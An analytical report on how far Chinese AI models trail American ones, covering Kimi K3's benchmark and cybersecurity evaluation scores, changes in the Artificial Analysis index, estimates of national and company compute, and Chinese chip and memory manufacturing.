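K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek V4, which made it by far the largest open-weight model. It appeared 49 days after Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 37 days after Fable 5 and a week after GPT-5.6 Sol. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, by the count of scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. On Arena, it beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages, and Axios declared America's commanding lead "gone". Moonshot was more modest and said that K3's overall performance still trailed those two models. (Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling its models.)

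Moonshot's choice of tests favoured K3. Of the 35 benchmarks, 24 concern images or agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. None covers hacking, biology or chemistry, and scaling01 found no serious test of mathematics among them. In Epoch's early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 465*, also suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to familiar benchmarks and somewhat weakened its general ability by doing so. Clark may be biased because he co-founded Anthropic, one of Moonshot's rivals, but scaling01's list of missing subjects is easy to check.

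The joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI covered one of the missing subjects, cybersecurity. Its first test, ExploitBench, contains 41 recent security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. K3 never reached the final stage, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

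The second test was the 32-step simulated network attack that UK AISI had also given V4 Pro. The network has about 20 machines, and the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models had completed it in six and seven out of ten. On this test, K3 was therefore further behind in reliability than in its best performance.

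These results come from a few preliminary tests. The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards, so K3 was compared with what those models can do rather than what ordinary customers can get from them. The Cybench scores also show that hacking had been a weak point of Chinese models since at least 2025. K3's results therefore show that it had not caught up in every area, but they probably overstate how far it was behind the frontier on everyday work.

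The British institute had meanwhile found that open-weight models were fewer months behind closed models at hacking than they had been. In a passage Clark quotes, it says GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them, while the lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. This is compatible with K3's poor showing, because the newest American models had improved a great deal in those months.

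### Weeks or months behind?

scaling01 calculated K3's lag on two indexes by finding the American models just above and just below it and counting the time since their release. On the Artificial Analysis index these were Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which gives 1.2 to 1.6 months. On the ECI they were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex, which gives 4.4 to 5.3 months. Epoch had not yet scored K3, so the second figure depends on scaling01's own estimate of 155.5, with a 90 per cent range of 153.9 to 158.2.

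The ECI figure is the better guide to general capability because it adjusts for each test's difficulty and used results that Epoch had obtained itself. At that time, 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index came from tests of agentic work and short coding problems, which were K3's strengths.

Both figures are backward-looking. scaling01 also estimated a forward-looking gap, the time a Chinese developer would need to match the best American model at the time. That model was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and its staff had been using in some form since February. scaling01 put its ECI score at about 161. The trend line for Chinese models would reach 161 in March 2027, eleven months after the announcement. Moonshot's own trend is steeper and would reach that score in late December 2026, about eight and a half months after the announcement.

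These forecasts assume that progress continues in a straight line, and their results depend on which index is used. Chinese models never catch up if the ECI trends continue, but they pass American models in late 2027 if the Artificial Analysis trends do. Within five months of the second forecast, the Artificial Analysis index had moved sharply in the opposite direction.

### Why the measures diverged in autumn 2026

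Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, expresses the gap as a percentage of performance. It averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the year before June 2026, then fell to 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-run newspaper China Daily reported a gap of about 3 per cent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Yet by early December the best Chinese model was 18 points, or 28 per cent, behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index.

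The two measures differ partly because the 3 per cent figure dates from before 27 October, when Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its index, with different tests. On the previous version, 4.3, the best open-weight model was also only 3 points behind, so the two measures roughly agreed.

| Date (2026) | Index version | American leader | Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
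| 17 July | 4.1 | Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 | 3 |
| 1 September | 4.1.1 | Fable 5.1, 66 | Kimi K3, about 57 | about 9 |
| 27 October | 4.3 | – | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| 27 October | 5 | Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 12 |
| 5 December | 5 | Fable 5.2, 65 | MiniMax-M4, 47 | 18 |

Raschka warns that scores from different versions mix changes in the tests with changes in the models, but some rows can still be compared. Artificial Analysis reported that its August update, version 4.1.1, moved most models by less than a point. The rise from 60 to 66 on 1 September, recorded in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026), was therefore a real American advance. It came less than seven weeks after K3. In July, scaling01 had argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back stronger models that would make K3 look less impressive, and Fable 5.1 bears that out.

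Moonshot responded by releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the gap narrowed back to three points. It is hard to tell how much of the narrowing was due to the new model, because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests again in early September, giving more weight to private ones "to prevent gaming".

The two rows for 27 October separate the effect of version 5. The models available that day were the same, so the new tests and weights account for the jump from 3 points to 12. Artificial Analysis now bases 60 per cent of the index on tests with private questions or answers. Three tests that are new or revised in version 5 produce most of the gap:

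- Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks, has a weight of 15 per cent. Opus 5.5 scored 59 per cent and K3.1 Pro scored 34, which adds 0.15 × 25, or about 3.8 points.
- HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, has a weight of 10 per cent. The scores were 68 and 37, which adds 3.1 points.
- FrontierCode 2.0 has a weight of 15 per cent and asks whether the people who run a software project would accept the model's changes. Opus 5.5 scored 46 per cent. K3.1 Pro scored 25, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026), which adds about 3.2 points.

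That accounts for 10 of the 12 points. The two models were nearly even overall on the remaining tests, and K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which measures how well models complete tasks using a computer's command line.

The reweighting lowered some Chinese models' scores much more than others'. MiniMax-M3 fell 25 points, from 44 in June to 19 on version 5. Fable 5.1, which led in September with 66, fell at least 11 points. It cannot have scored above 55 on version 5 because it was not among the top three models, which were Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. An updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 32, 26 points behind Opus 5.5, although the model's original release had brought Bloomberg's gap down to 3 per cent.

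Those nine points at least partly reflect a real gap. Private tests had already shown a larger gap than public ones in the spring, and version 5 probably measures demanding work better than earlier versions did. The switch to new tests on 27 October exposed a weakness that Chinese models already had. Some of that weakness may come from limited training on scientific work rather than earlier tuning to public tests.

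The next six points are a real change, because both rows use version 5. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Artificial Analysis gives it 65 points in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and gives MiniMax-M4 47 in *MiniMax-M4*. The best American score had risen by seven points in under two weeks, and the best Chinese score by one point in under six weeks.

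More computing at the time of use cannot fully explain the American lead over M4. Fable 5.2 does cost far more, at $26.54 per task against $1.74 for M4, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol beat M4 by ten points at a lower cost. 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, cites Artificial Analysis figures showing that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01 per task. The article also notes that no Chinese models remained in the top ten, down from three in January.

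Although the gain was only one point, several Chinese companies were improving fast. M4 scored 28 points more than M3, which MiniMax had released six months earlier, and Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored ten more than GLM-5.3. But they were catching up with Moonshot, and neither moved far past it. The gap with US models could shrink again with the next strong Chinese release, as it did in July. MiniMax is working on M4.1, and its head of developer relations expects the new model to narrow the gap with Opus 5.5 but would not promise that it would win.

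A gap in points on version 5 can't be converted into months without scores for older American models on the same tests. The nine-month figure that circulated in late November comes from the headline of Ahmed (2026), *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article blames export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. It says that Chinese models "may" fall up to nine months behind, so the figure is better read as a warning than as a measurement. CAISI's estimate of eight months and Epoch's of four to six both predate K3 and the autumn's American releases.

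| Date | Source | Method | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, Chinese models against the American frontier | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| May 2026 | CAISI | Nine benchmarks, two of them not public; V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI, open-weight against closed models | 4 to 6 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI, quoted by Clark | Hacking tests, open-weight against closed models | 4 to 7 months |
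| July 2026 | scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index; Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | ECI, with an estimated score for Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, reported by China Daily | Percentage difference in performance | About 3 per cent |
| October 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Index version 5, open-weight models against the leader | 12 points (3 on version 4.3) |
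| November 2026 | Ahmed | News analysis of where the gap may go | Up to 9 months |
| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Index version 5, best Chinese model against the leader | 18 points |

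## How much less computing power do Chinese developers have?

Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, a ratio of about seven to one, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That ratio is a poor guide to the gap between any two companies, because a few large firms hold much of each country's compute, or between single training runs, because a developer with few chips can still put most of them into one model.

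### Converting chips to a common unit

Because chips differ greatly in speed, researchers usually express national totals of computing power in H100-equivalents. They convert a chip by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains.

| Chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 and B300 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia H100 and H800 | 1 |
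| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.76 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.34 |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 |

The values for the B200, B300 and 910C come from *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), and the others are derived from ChinaTalk's totals. Cottier and Bye estimated how much compute Huawei has at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. They worked out the site's power capacity from the cooling equipment in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings. They arrived at about 105,000 910Cs, or 105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100-equivalents, plus 8,000 of the older 910Bs. Their total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

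The conversion counts only arithmetic, like the TPP formula in the export rules. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as 224,000 H100-equivalents, although ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at serving users. The unit therefore understates how many users China's chips can serve. It probably overstates their capacity for training. In the table, one B300 equals a little over three 910Cs, but Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that a B300 delivers eight to ten times as much as a 910C in frontier training, where communication delays and breakdowns hold back large clusters.

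### National totals

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5 to 14 per cent, mainly because they count different chips. The lowest comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. It leaves out chips that were smuggled, rented abroad or made by Chinese companies other than Huawei.

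ChinaTalk tried to include all of these and estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is 14 per cent of the world total of about 20 million. Chips rented abroad supplied about 1 million, Chinese-made chips 0.9 million, and legal imports and smuggling a little over 0.45 million each. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the computing power needed to train and serve China's models, also came to about 2.8 million.

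Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's total falls to 1.8 million, or 9 per cent of the world's, close to Epoch's 10 per cent. ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch, though, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two estimates were independent. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (one petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second). If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, which is also close to ChinaTalk's total.

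The United States has about five times as much AI computing power as China if the chips China rents are counted as China's. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at nine to one. The gap also seems to be growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data, says that 78 per cent of new AI computing power went to the United States in the first half of 2026. The same report puts China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18 per cent by number. Since China has only 10 per cent of the computing power, its average chip must be about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

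The gap is even wider at the largest sites. SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has about 14 times the computing capacity of Horinger. Cottier and Bye thought only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reports a much bigger site, which Zhipu (now also called Z.ai) has filled with Chinese chips and partly switched on. At full power, it would have more than three times Horinger's capacity. Cottier and Bye found no Chinese site of that size in operation four months later, so most of it was probably not yet running.

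### The companies

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). At a summit in Beijing in January 2026, Chinese executives described American infrastructure as ten to a hundred times larger, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said there was a less than 20 per cent chance that a Chinese company would surpass OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years.

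Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers were using at the end of 2025, including rented chips. The table compares those figures with ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China.

| User | Million H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
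| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 |
| All of China, including chips rented abroad | 2.8 | 1.8 to 4.8 |

OpenAI and Anthropic together were using about as much compute as every company, university and government body in China could access. OpenAI had quadrupled its computing power in each of the previous two years, and it has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

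The best recent figure for DeepSeek comes from a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors in July 2026. Cunningham reports that Liang Wenfeng, the company's founder, said it had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. If each B-series chip is worth 2.5 H100s, that is about 10,000 H100s, less than 1 per cent of OpenAI's capacity seven months earlier. The true gap is smaller because DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips, which it still appears to reserve for its most important training runs.

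DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). At Liang's ratio of four to one, they would be equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. That would greatly increase DeepSeek's computing power, but it is about 6 per cent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

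The tenfold gap between Anthropic and two small start-ups probably exaggerates the disadvantage of Alibaba and ByteDance, which are much richer. Epoch's figures on users cover only American developers. Parrack assumes that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which may be more accurate for China's largest companies.

China could in principle also pool its chips. Its 2.8 million H100-equivalents exceed the total of any one American developer at the end of 2025. But Cunningham points out that chips from different Chinese makers use different software, number formats and communication systems, so they can't simply be joined into one training cluster. These chips could still run experiments and serve users, freeing the best machines for the main training run.

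### Single training runs

Developers rarely publish the compute used to train a model, so outsiders estimate it from the number of parameters and training tokens. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network, so only the parameters in use count towards the estimate. LongCat 2.0, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion on each token. Meituan trained it on about 35 trillion tokens, so the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives 6 × 4.8 × 10¹⁰ × 3.5 × 10¹³, or about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

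| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Source | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 4 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI | A guess that assumes GPT-4o as the base and little compute after pretraining |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI | An outside estimate |
| Meituan LongCat 2.0 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Cunningham | Leaves out attention and other overheads |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Cunningham | Moonshot has not disclosed the number of tokens |

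The estimate of K3's training compute uses LongCat's token count, so it would double if Moonshot used twice as many tokens. By this estimate, K3 took six times as much compute as R1, which came out eighteen months earlier, but less than the guess for o1, a model from 2024. K3 is far more capable than o1, so training compute alone is a weak guide to which model is better.

In April 2026, Epoch AI found that the gap in computing power between American and Chinese training runs had grown, "though not dramatically so". The gap is hard to interpret because the largest runs do not always produce the best models. Epoch thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, for example, were probably inefficient for their size.

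China can comfortably carry out a training run like K3's. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete the pretraining in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 depending on how fully the chips are used and how often they fail. The same number of Nvidia GB300s could in theory do it in five days. A delay of a few weeks would not stop a developer from competing. The shortage of computing power matters more for the work before and after the final run.

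### Experiments and users

OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and development and the other half for serving users, according to Epoch AI. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments. Cunningham estimates that the final training run may take a fifth or less of the compute needed to develop a model. For OpenAI, that would be a tenth or less of its total compute.

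Experiments take so much computing power because small tests can mislead. Some improvements, including the Transformer design behind today's language models, give larger savings at larger scales, so a developer has to retest promising ideas at increasing scales before using them in the main run. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on final runs. Epoch takes this as a sign that copying published ideas has not saved them the cost of finding out what works.

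A developer with a tenth of its rival's compute can run a tenth as many experiments, or run smaller ones with less reliable results. Its research is not necessarily ten times slower, because many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, and extra chips cannot speed up that sequence. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute might make research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. If the same relation held for a tenfold advantage, the developer with more compute would do research about three times as fast.

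The capability gap has grown and shrunk since 2023, although a lasting difference of that size in computing power should make it grow every year. This suggests that Chinese developers have been getting some of the benefit of American research without doing that research themselves, or wasting less of their own compute. The American advantage may matter more in future because American developers can run more copies of their best models as research assistants. Epoch AI says this could widen the capability gap even if the ratio of compute stays the same.

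Serving users, by contrast, takes computing power for every answer. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's business customers and outside software developers demand 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, not counting its free chatbot. Under realistic conditions, DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips could process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with V4 Pro, or 11 to 17 trillion with the smaller V4 Flash. DeepSeek can therefore meet the demand if most requests go to Flash, the weaker model, which already handles an estimated 70 per cent of its agentic traffic.

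Reinforcement learning works well on the same chips that serve users, so heavy usage leaves less capacity for training the next model. A company can keep more chips for research by raising prices or limiting usage, but it loses revenue.

### Capital spending

Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026. That averages $162 billion per company, nine times Alibaba's yearly figure.

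Much of this money does not buy chips for frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that American developers have increased their computing power faster than the world's total has grown by taking a larger share of it. Once they use most of the available compute, their computing power can grow only as fast as chip production allows.

Chinese companies spend less partly because they earn less. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Even without export controls, the start-ups would struggle to pay for a million H100s. The controls also reduce how much computing power each yuan buys. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, put American companies' investment at four to five times that of their Chinese counterparts and Huawei's system at about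 half the cost-efficiency of what American companies could buy. Multiplying these rough figures gives American companies an eight- to tenfold advantage in new computing power.

### Can cheap electricity make up for weaker chips?

Adamson, Khan and colleagues note in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* that China has several times the generating capacity of the United States. China has also been adding capacity much faster. In theory, a country with spare power can make up for inefficient chips by running more of them.

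Chinese developers need more power for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site uses 170 megawatts for its 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts each. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which works out at 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Matching OpenAI with Horinger's mix of chips would therefore take about 3.7 gigawatts, and China's grid could carry the extra load.

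It would also take about 2.3 million 910Cs. Huawei had sold about 907,000 by the end of March 2026, along with 600,000 910Bs. Running all of those chips at Horinger's efficiency would take about 1.9 gigawatts, as much as OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. China has far too few accelerators to use its spare electricity. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia.

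Cheap power doesn't save much money either. At an assumed price of 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour, Horinger's computers would use about $120 million of electricity a year. Epoch puts the site's capital cost at $6.4 billion, so five years of free electricity would save only about a tenth of that. The advantage is even smaller with newer chips. Cunningham estimates that the 950DT uses about as much energy per token as a GB300 when serving users, although it takes about three 950DTs to do the work of one GB300.

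China has far fewer chips than it could power, so chips are still what limits its computing capacity. American companies were also short of chips in May 2026, when CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, called chip production "a binding constraint" on new AI computing capacity. Power could become the tighter limit in the United States first, because *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes growing difficulties there with the grid, permits and local politics. China would benefit only if it had enough chips to fill its own data centres, which is why the LessWrong discussion puts a possible Chinese lead in compute after 2030 and links it to China mastering EUV lithography.

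## Can China manufacture enough advanced chips and memory?

An accelerator combines memory with logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Chinese factories can probably make logic dies for several million accelerators a year, but they make far too little HBM for them. Huawei, China's leading designer of accelerators, has filled most of the gap in 2026 with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory and with a slower substitute. *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), an overview from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, estimates that Chinese logic manufacturing is three to five years behind TSMC and that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is three to four years behind the global leaders.

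### How SMIC prints 7 nm circuits without EUV

SMIC is China's largest foundry, a company that makes chips for other companies to their designs. Its advanced lines use immersion DUV machines, which have a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and the factory then etches the pattern into the wafer. In a dense pattern, the narrowest line the machine can print is

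line width = k₁ × λ / NA.

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k₁ depends on the process and can't fall below 0.25. Immersion DUV machines have a λ of 193 nm and an NA of 1.35, so the lines they print in one exposure can't be narrower than about 36 nm. The gaps must be just as wide, which puts the lines at least 72 nm apart from centre to centre, and in practice factories manage about 80 nm. The finest wires in a 7 nm-class chip are about 40 nm apart ("7 nm" is a label, not a measurement). EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, short enough to print such wires in one exposure.

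With DUV, SMIC has to pattern the layer in several steps, a method called multiple patterning. In the simplest form, the factory prints every second line, etches those lines, coats the wafer again and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. In another form, the factory prints lines in a single exposure, deposits a thin film on both sides of each line and then removes the line, which leaves two walls in its place. Repeating the film steps turns each pair of walls into four. Further exposures then cut the lines to length.

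A layer that needs three exposures takes three times as much time on the lithography machine as a layer that needs one. Each extra exposure also adds another round of coating, etching and cleaning.

The passes must also line up. If a second set of lines is meant to leave a 20 nm gap on each side but lands 4 nm off, one gap shrinks to 16 nm and the other grows to 24 nm. Wires that are too close can short-circuit or slow each other down. Each extra pass can also ruin some dies. If every extra pass spoils half a per cent of the dies, 30 extra passes spoil about 14 per cent.

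The method has no sharp physical limit at these sizes, but each reduction in spacing requires more passes and leaves less room for error in each pass. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* treats 7 nm as the practical limit. Epoch AI thinks SMIC can approach the density of a 5 nm process but will get no further this decade. Beyond that point, the extra transistors would not justify the cost of the added machine time and discarded dies.

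*Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes SMIC's success at 7 nm to ASML machines that Chinese companies stockpiled before the restrictions. That success therefore does not show that China can do without foreign equipment.

### SMIC's nodes, yields and capacity

SMIC's statements mostly describe the whole company. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that it used 93.7 per cent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026. Third-quarter revenue reached a record $3.19 billion, and demand for AI-related chips exceeded the company's forecast, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. But SMIC's examples were power, specialty memory and controller chips rather than accelerators.

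Teardowns provide better evidence about SMIC's technology. One examined Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, which SMIC made on its N+3 process. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) places the process in the 7 nm class, with denser circuits than before but much lower efficiency than foreign rivals. Epoch AI estimates that N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia will use for its Rubin accelerators. It expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to raise density by about 20 per cent.

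Yield, the share of dies that work, is the least certain figure. *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year*, an older press report copied to the SemiWiki forum, gave an expected yield of about 30 per cent for a 5 nm process and a price 50 per cent above TSMC's. *SMIC's Current 5nm Yields Rumored To Be In The 60-70 Percent Range* (Sohail, July 2025) repeated a tipster's claim of twice that yield, which others disputed. Neither figure is a company statement or a measurement. Yields are also hard to interpret without the die size, because a small phone chip is much less likely to contain a defect than a large accelerator die.

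Foundries measure capacity in wafers a month. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the main analyst estimate for SMIC. Unnamed sources gave the Japanese newspaper Nikkei a much lower figure, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, has also reportedly begun making 7 nm-class chips, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

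| Producer | Wafers a month at 7 nm or better | Source | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 | SemiAnalysis | Analyst estimate |
| All of China | Fewer than 20,000 in early 2026, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years | TrendForce | Unnamed sources |
| Hua Hong | Several thousand by the end of 2026 | heise online | Press report |

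SemiAnalysis's estimate for SMIC alone, which it calls conservative, is more than twice what Nikkei's sources estimate for all of China. SemiAnalysis may be counting installed equipment while Nikkei's sources count actual output, but neither estimate is detailed enough to confirm this. Some of Nikkei's sources also mentioned a government target of another 500,000 wafers by 2030, which looks very ambitious because China still depends on imported lithography machines.

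Huawei is building its own factories and working with SMIC on process technology, according to SemiAnalysis. But it shares SMIC's advanced lines with other chip designers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's 7nm capacity a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than the ability to design them. Central and local governments help decide how much capacity each designer gets, according to Nikkei Asia reporting published by KrASIA in *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*.

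### From wafer to accelerator

Huawei's main accelerator in 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each. A 300 mm wafer holds only about 80 complete dies of this size. Its area of about 70,700 mm² would be enough for 106, but some of that area is lost at the edge because the dies are rectangular and the wafer is round.

If defects fall randomly across the wafer, the chance that a die has none is

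yield = e^(−area × defect density).

For a die of 6.65 cm², the yield is e^(−0.665), or 51 per cent, at 0.1 defects per cm². At 0.3 defects per cm², it is e^(−1.995), or 14 per cent. Tripling the defect density therefore reduces the number of working dies per wafer from 41 to 11.

Yearly output also depends on how many wafers go to accelerators. The table assumes 20,000 a month, which is the upper limit of SemiAnalysis's baseline forecast for Huawei's Ascend chips and close to Nikkei's figure for all of China. The table compares the 910C with the newer Ascend 950, which has two dies of about 400 mm².

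| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | 51% | 67% |
| Yield at 0.3 defects per cm² | 14% | 30% |
| Accelerators a year at 0.1 defects per cm² | 4.9 million | 11.5 million |
| Accelerators a year at 0.3 defects per cm² | 1.3 million | 5.2 million |

These are upper limits on what the wafers could supply. Some accelerators fail when the factory joins the dies and memory into one package, and Epoch AI assumes 80 per cent survive. But a manufacturer can sometimes sell a die with a small defect by switching off the faulty part.

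SMIC's defect density is unknown. Epoch AI uses an illustrative yield of 70 per cent for a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip, which implies 0.26 defects per cm², towards the worse end of the table. At that level, about 18 per cent of the 910C's dies would work, against 35 per cent of the 950's. Epoch thinks this is probably why Huawei made its dies smaller. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also describes small dies and advanced packaging as a way for China to offset its older processes. However, the smaller dies leave each 950 with 40 per cent less logic silicon than a 910C.

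### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

The 910C's sales are weak evidence of how many advanced chips SMIC can make, because TSMC made many of the 910C's dies. According to Epoch AI, Huawei evaded the export controls in 2024 by ordering about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. A later teardown of the 910C found TSMC logic dies and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

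If each wafer cost about $10,000, Huawei got 50,000 of them. At 0.1 defects per cm², a reasonable assumption for TSMC's mature process, those wafers would contain about 2 million good dies, enough for a million 910Cs before packaging losses. Huawei had sold slightly fewer 910Cs than that by March 2026, so this one evasion could have supplied most of them. As that stock runs out, Huawei has to rely much more on SMIC.

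### High-bandwidth memory

The layers of an HBM stack are ordinary memory chips, called DRAM. The manufacturer etches holes through the silicon and fills them with copper to carry signals between layers. It grinds the wafers down to a few hundredths of a millimetre, cuts them into dies and joins eight or twelve dies into a stack with tiny beads of solder. A slice of silicon with thousands of fine wires connects the finished stacks to the logic dies.

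One bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer has a 95 per cent chance of success, 66 per cent of eight-layer stacks will work but only 54 per cent of twelve-layer stacks. Epoch AI thinks CXMT is more likely to be mass-producing eight-layer than twelve-layer stacks for this generation of Huawei's chips.

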